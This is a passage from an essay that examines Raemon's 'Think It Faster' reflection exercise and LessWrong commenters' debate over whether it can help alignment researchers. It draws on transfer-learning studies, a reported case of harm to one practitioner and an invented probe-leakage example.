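Mo Putera, commenting on mesaoptimizer's repost, noticed a wish to believe that such a speed-up was possible, took that as a warning sign, and asked for a way to prove the claim wrong that didn't involve trying it for years. DPiepgrass suggested trying it and seeing whether you reach wrong conclusions, but added that this test fails if your shortcuts also keep you from noticing your mistakes.

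Some people may gain little from the exercise. A software engineer commented that thinking one and a half times better wouldn't consistently raise the output their employer valued, and that their most demanding hobby, learning Japanese, depended more on volume and repetition than on clever strategies. In side projects, they expected to gain more from learning to use AI agents well, partly because getting the solution right the first time matters less when you can try things quickly. Raemon's debugging habits show that a programmer can find uses for the exercise, but the engineer is right that it only helps where thinking is what takes the time.

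### A report of harm

R S, another commenter on the December post, had independently developed much the same habit and blamed it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that took one and a half to two years to reduce. R S spent many hours a day stuck in loops of thought, trying to get some value out of generalising and to compress everything into simple models. It took months of therapy to identify the habit as the cause. R S found the idea of thinking it faster the first time particularly paralysing, because it implied having to get every thought right immediately. R S called the exercise a very bad idea for some people.

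In reply to R S's warning, Raemon said that time spent on improving one's thinking during working hours has to produce a benefit within a week, with looser rules for evenings and weekends. Raemon's daily practice was a version that took 5 to 10 minutes in the morning. Raemon told another commenter that a general target was to spend about 10% of one's time on this kind of reflection, to guard against self-improvement work that never proves useful.

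One case can't show how common the problem is, or whether the habit caused the disorder. Compulsively reviewing one's own thoughts is a familiar symptom of the disorder, so the disorder may just as well have caused the habit. The risk to someone with that tendency is the same either way, and parts of the exercise could increase it. Raemon tells people that "I couldn't have done better" is almost always false, which gives an anxious reader no obvious point at which to stop. A time limit provides one, if the person can keep to it.

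R S found it helpful to give up the goal of proving each solution, end the search early, and stop trying to write down every finding. R S now often gets better results by leaving a problem to unconscious thought. R S had also come to doubt whether deliberate review was real learning, but acknowledged that this doubt might be jealousy of people for whom it works. Raemon agreed that knowing when to leave a problem to the subconscious is an important skill.

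## Can it make someone a better alignment researcher?

Raemon developed this training largely with AI alignment in mind, but nobody has yet shown that it helps anyone do alignment research. The case for expecting it to help begins with Raemon's argument in *Rationality Research Report* that some problems need one person to absorb ten or more years of experience, so adding more researchers doesn't solve them. A mentor is the obvious way to speed someone up, but Raemon thinks there are too few mentors. So it would be valuable to find habits of thought that people can train without a mentor, or with teachers from outside the field.

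MATS, a programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with experienced ones, can help someone develop research taste in one branch of the field, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models. It is less clear how that person should choose a branch or know when to leave it. Raemon hopes there is a general skill of research taste that would help with this.

One training plan starts in fields where people agree on who the experts are. The experts describe situations, ask what you would do and what you think will happen next, and list the principles they actually follow. You try to work out the answers and guess the principles. Between exercises, you ask yourself how you could have arrived at the right answer. After several fields, you should have some feel for which intuitions carry over. Raemon likes the plan but admits that it would take a very long time and might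 not work that well.

In early 2024, while MATS was running at the venue where Raemon works, Raemon tried two smaller experiments. The first was a one-day workshop on metacognition, based on the *Thinking Physics* exercise. The second was a set of one-to-one sessions with three MATS scholars on making plans and anticipating surprises. Raemon did not report whether either affected the scholars' research. Raemon's experiments during this period did leave the impression that people have very different skill gaps, which makes it hard to design one programme for everybody.

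Raemon also changed their mind about senior researchers, who at first seemed not to need help with metacognition. Raemon now thinks most of them know the relevant principles but don't always have them in mind, and so may spend too long on an attractive problem before testing the part most likely to make the work fail. The best time to help is just after something has obviously gone wrong, when the researcher has a concrete failure to examine and a reason to care. Raemon asks "why?" repeatedly, usually six or seven times, until they find a mistake in reasoning. This is similar to Think It Faster, except that someone else asks the questions.

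### Do feedback loops suit a young science?

A long comment under *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* argues that feedback loops are a poor fit for early science. The commenter doesn't object to reflecting on your thinking, but says that a feedback loop, in the original sense, needs a goal, a way to measure your distance from it, and a way to get closer. Engineers usually have all three, but in early science you don't know what you are aiming at, and much of the work is coming up with possibilities that nobody has considered.

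The commenter's example is Darwin, who boarded the Beagle assuming, like almost all naturalists, that species were created separately and never changed. Darwin did use feedback, for instance by predicting what rock formations would look like before he reached them, and this may have helped him notice small differences that other people missed. But it's hard to see what feedback would have led him to the idea that species change when he wasn't already considering it. *Thinking Physics* doesn't seem to train the ability to come up with such ideas either, because somebody else has already found the right question.

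The commenter also thought that putting feedback first could do harm. Early science often requires researchers to stay confused for years about something they can't explain clearly to colleagues or funders. Researchers who insist on clear feedback may abandon the work, or settle for the nearest concept that already has a formal definition. The commenter thought alignment was at this stage, since researchers have no precise, agreed definitions of intelligence, agency or deception.

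Raemon replied that the post was about training, not about how to do the research itself. Raemon thought people were already drifting towards machine learning experiments with clear results and away from the harder problems. The other common approach was to pick a direction, explore it for years, and hope to have good research taste, which Raemon compared to a lottery. Raemon wanted training to offer something better than either, but agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate and expected to give up if six months of work didn't produce much better exercises.

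This answers the worry about harm better than it answers the point about Darwin. You can review physics puzzles on Saturday and stay confused about agency for the rest of the week, but if every puzzle gives you the question, you get no practice at finding questions.

Think It Faster avoids part of the problem, because you do the review afterwards and don't need a clear goal when you start. Once Darwin believed that species change, he could have gone back through his notes to find the first observation that should have bothered him. The review would have come too late to help him discover evolution, but it might have helped with his next discovery. I worry more about the 15-minute standard. It is a useful challenge when you review a screen design, but a researcher who applies it to a foundational question may conclude that a year of necessary confusion was wasted.

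### Would the practice carry over?

Adam Scholl, another commenter on the 2023 post, noticed that people who practise with tight feedback mostly choose trivial problems, such as simple video games or already solved science problems. Scholl thought this was no coincidence, and guessed that the practice would mostly transfer to other trivial problems, where progress is easy to check because the solution, or at least a method for finding it, is known. Raemon replied that hardly anyone had tried using solved science problems mainly to find better ways of thinking.

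Scholl conceded that Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist, was an awkward case. Faraday had excellent feedback from his experiments and was also excellent at finding the next question in a field without settled theory, so the two can go together. But his feedback came from the phenomena he was trying to understand, so his example is less encouraging for someone who hopes to learn about AI by playing *Baba Is You*.

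A different commenter, on the February 2024 report, doubted that much of any method is general. The commenter's example was the advice to break a skill into subskills and work on the important ones. People in many fields might truthfully say that they do this, but without detailed knowledge of the field, the advice only produces a list of too many options. The commenter guessed that about 95% of a program for finding useful subskills would be specific to the field, so improving the general 5% would soon stop helping. The commenter also thought that most discoverers had happened to be interested in the right thing at the right time, and that general principles might prevent bad research without producing great research.

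Raemon replied that he or she had tried to learn to think on purpose and had somewhat succeeded. Raemon also argued that some skills are useful in more places than others. Algebra helps with science, engineering and business, and asking what your goal is, or how you would know you were getting closer to it, should help in even more fields. Raemon agreed that science normally works much as the commenter described, but didn't expect it to be fast enough for the problems Raemon cares about. Raemon also accepted that a month spent on machine learning or mathematical proofs would have been useful sooner than a month spent on general skills. But it wasn't obvious which of those subjects an alignment researcher should learn, so the general skills seemed worth the time.

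The reply is reasonable, but it means the training is most valuable for choosing a direction, where it is also hardest to tell whether the training worked. Another reader of the 2023 post argued that you may as well practise in the field itself if it has good feedback, and asked how you would know that the practice had transferred if the field's feedback is bad.

Ruby, who selected Think It Faster for LessWrong's curated list, thought something was missing and was inclined to agree with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that the training needs to include a lot of technical study. One commenter who makes this case could think of only two people who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through deliberate training, the alignment researchers Nate Soares and Alex Turner. Both had taught themselves a great deal of technical material and practised asking how they could have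 noticed things faster. The commenter put the total effort at a year or two of full-time work, spread over three to five years. Two successes are too few to establish which part of the training mattered, but they suggest that the review works best alongside serious study.

### A made-up research example

Domenic, the software engineer who expected little benefit at work, thought the exercise could be important for novel research and wished some of the examples came from such research. Here is an invented one.

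A researcher wants to know whether a language model internally represents a statement as true or false. She collects 600 statements and records 4,000 numbers from inside the model as it reads each one. She trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict "true" or "false" from those numbers. It scores 98% on the first afternoon. She spends two weeks repeating this for different layers of the model, two more on other models, and a fifth week writing it up. Then a colleague suggests randomly shuffling the "true" and "false" labels and training the probe again. It still scores 98%. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with truth, so the probe can't have got that score by detecting it. A mistake in her code had put the test statements into the training set, and with 4,000 numbers for each of only 600 statements, the probe could memorise the answers.

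Think It Faster works well here. The long list covers five weeks, and the short one has three steps: get a high score, shuffle the labels, find the bug. She could have taken the shorter route at the time, because she had a clue on the first afternoon. Her first attempt scored a surprisingly good 98%, which could have made her suspicious but instead made her feel relieved. Her trigger-action plan might be "When a probe first scores above 90%, I will shuffle the labels before doing anything else." More broadly, before building on any result, she could ask whether she would have got it even if her idea were wrong.

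The example also gives some support to the commenter's 95%. The broad lesson would have made her suspicious, but to test her suspicion within the hour she needed to know about label shuffling or invent it. Someone who had practised only on physics puzzles might have had the right suspicion without knowing how to test it.

Now suppose the same researcher is deciding whether to spend the next three years on probes or on the mathematical theory of agents. The worksheet starts from the solution, and she doesn't have one. Three years later she may have several papers and still not know whether the other choice would have done more to make AI safe. Without knowing which choice was right, she can't look for a faster way to reach it. She can still review smaller parts of the decision, such as how long she kept working after finding a fatal flaw in her plan. But giving up on a direction doesn't show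 that it was wrong, so a lesson about quitting sooner could make her next decision worse.

### What studies of transfer have found

Raemon commissioned a literature review from the LessWrong user niplav, who published it in April 2024 as *Transfer Learning in Humans*. niplav spent about 20 hours on it, looked at 50 papers and read ten of them in full. None of the studies tests Think It Faster, and most involved school pupils, university students or military trainees. The review mainly helps estimate how much to expect from training of this general kind.

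Far transfer, meaning improvement on problems substantially different from the ones people trained on, seems possible but takes a lot of work. In a 1986 study, Herrnstein and colleagues gave Venezuelan pupils of about 13 a course in decision-making, four days a week for a year. Their average scores on three tests of general ability were higher than those of pupils who took another course, by 0.35, 0.43 and 0.11 standard deviations (an effect size written as *d*). niplav thought the older studies looked okay but wanted to examine them more closely, since they come from a period when psychology's standards were poor. A year of classes also takes far more time than a weekly five-minute review.

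The most encouraging result for Raemon concerns error management training, in which learners explore freely while trainers encourage them to make mistakes and reflect on them. Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis covered 2,183 people learning software tools or programming languages. Those with this training did better than those whose training discouraged mistakes, by 0.44 standard deviations overall and by 0.8 on tasks that required them to adapt what they had learned. But the advantage appeared only when learners got clear feedback about whether they had made an error. A researcher gets that kind of feedback in the probe example, but much less of it when choosing a research direction. These learners also stayed within software, whereas Raemon's exercise would have to carry skills from a puzzle game to alignment research.

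Other closely similar practices have weaker support. The mathematician George Pólya's method for solving problems ends with "look back". niplav found three studies of the method, all on Indonesian schoolchildren. One had no random assignment, one reported an effect so large that niplav suspected an error or fraud, and one was too confusingly written to use. Auqui-Caceres and Furlan (2023) review how organisations learn to question their own assumptions, and report that briefing and debriefing sessions failed to produce this kind of learning, allegedly because the sessions didn't include passing anything up the hierarchy.

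Methods that extract knowledge from experts did much better. Trainers interview experts in detail, collect difficult cases, and turn these into simulations, which sometimes speeds up training more than tenfold. niplav thought this might be important for alignment too, though it is hard in a field that disagrees about who its experts are. For problems with no experts, niplav suggested learning from the most closely related fields. niplav's general advice was to analyse errors explicitly and get feedback on both the process and the outcome. Raemon's exercise includes error analysis, but the person doing it usually has to judge the process without help.

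Laboratory studies may also underestimate transfer. One reader of Raemon's report cited an argument by Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander that participants in these studies learn the first subject only superficially. Experts apply ideas from their own field to other subjects all the time, as when an economist sees supply and demand in an unfamiliar situation. This is a good reason to be less pessimistic about transfer, but it favours Wentworth's recipe, since you first have to know something deeply.

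### How could anyone find out?

Raemon's 2023 plan to give people hard problems in random order would test transfer directly. Each problem would take a couple of hours to a couple of days, and the whole programme would ideally take a few months. Comparing people who reach a problem early with others who reach it late would control for its difficulty. Raemon also wanted a control group that skips most of the programme, and perhaps an IQ test or something similar at the start and end. To avoid teaching to the test, Raemon later suggested having someone else write questions in fields that Raemon knows nothing about.

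As described, the design couldn't separate the effect of Think It Faster from that of practice. Everyone does both, so if the late group does better, it might simply be from having solved more hard problems. Randomly assigning half the participants to spend the reflection time on extra problems instead would fix this. A simple comparison would need roughly 130 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, like the one on the first of the Venezuelan tests. Measuring each person on many problems would reduce that number, but the study would still occupy a lot of people for months.

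Raemon never ran the full experiment. The team wanted to concentrate on LessWrong, nobody came forward as a cofounder, and the people Raemon most wanted as subjects mostly couldn't commit full-time. Raemon ran short workshops instead. Six months after the first one, participants valued it at $1,100 on average, up from about $800 at the time of the workshop, although some said it hadn't really been valuable. Raemon expected lower ratings from the second and third workshops. Raemon now puts more weight on helping people track whether the practice improves their own work, because a trial gives only a group average and doesn't show whether the practice is worthwhile for a particular person. That is reasonable for an individual deciding whether to keep going, but anyone deciding whether to put a hundred young researchers through the training needs the average.

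A much less demanding test would suit Mo Putera's question under mesaoptimizer's repost. One reader of the 2023 post had already tried something close to this with Snakebird, a puzzle video game. The reader forgot solutions within minutes of finding them, so Raemon suggested writing notes to their past self on the principles for solving a level, without listing the moves, to test whether the lessons were any good. The notes helped only some of the time. After about ten hours of play, the reader beat six bonus levels that had previously seemed impossible, but this could have come from ordinary practice.

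A better test would use two friends who have never seen the levels. You could give one your notes and the other equally long generic advice, then compare their times across a dozen or so levels. If your notes never help more than the generic advice, your reviews probably aren't producing usable lessons. A researcher could do something similar at work by writing down each mistake that lost her more than a day, with her plan for avoiding it, and counting how often the same kind of mistake recurs over the next three months. If she is still forgetting to shuffle the labels by then, the exercise isn't working for her. She has no comparable way to check whether she should have been working on probes at all.
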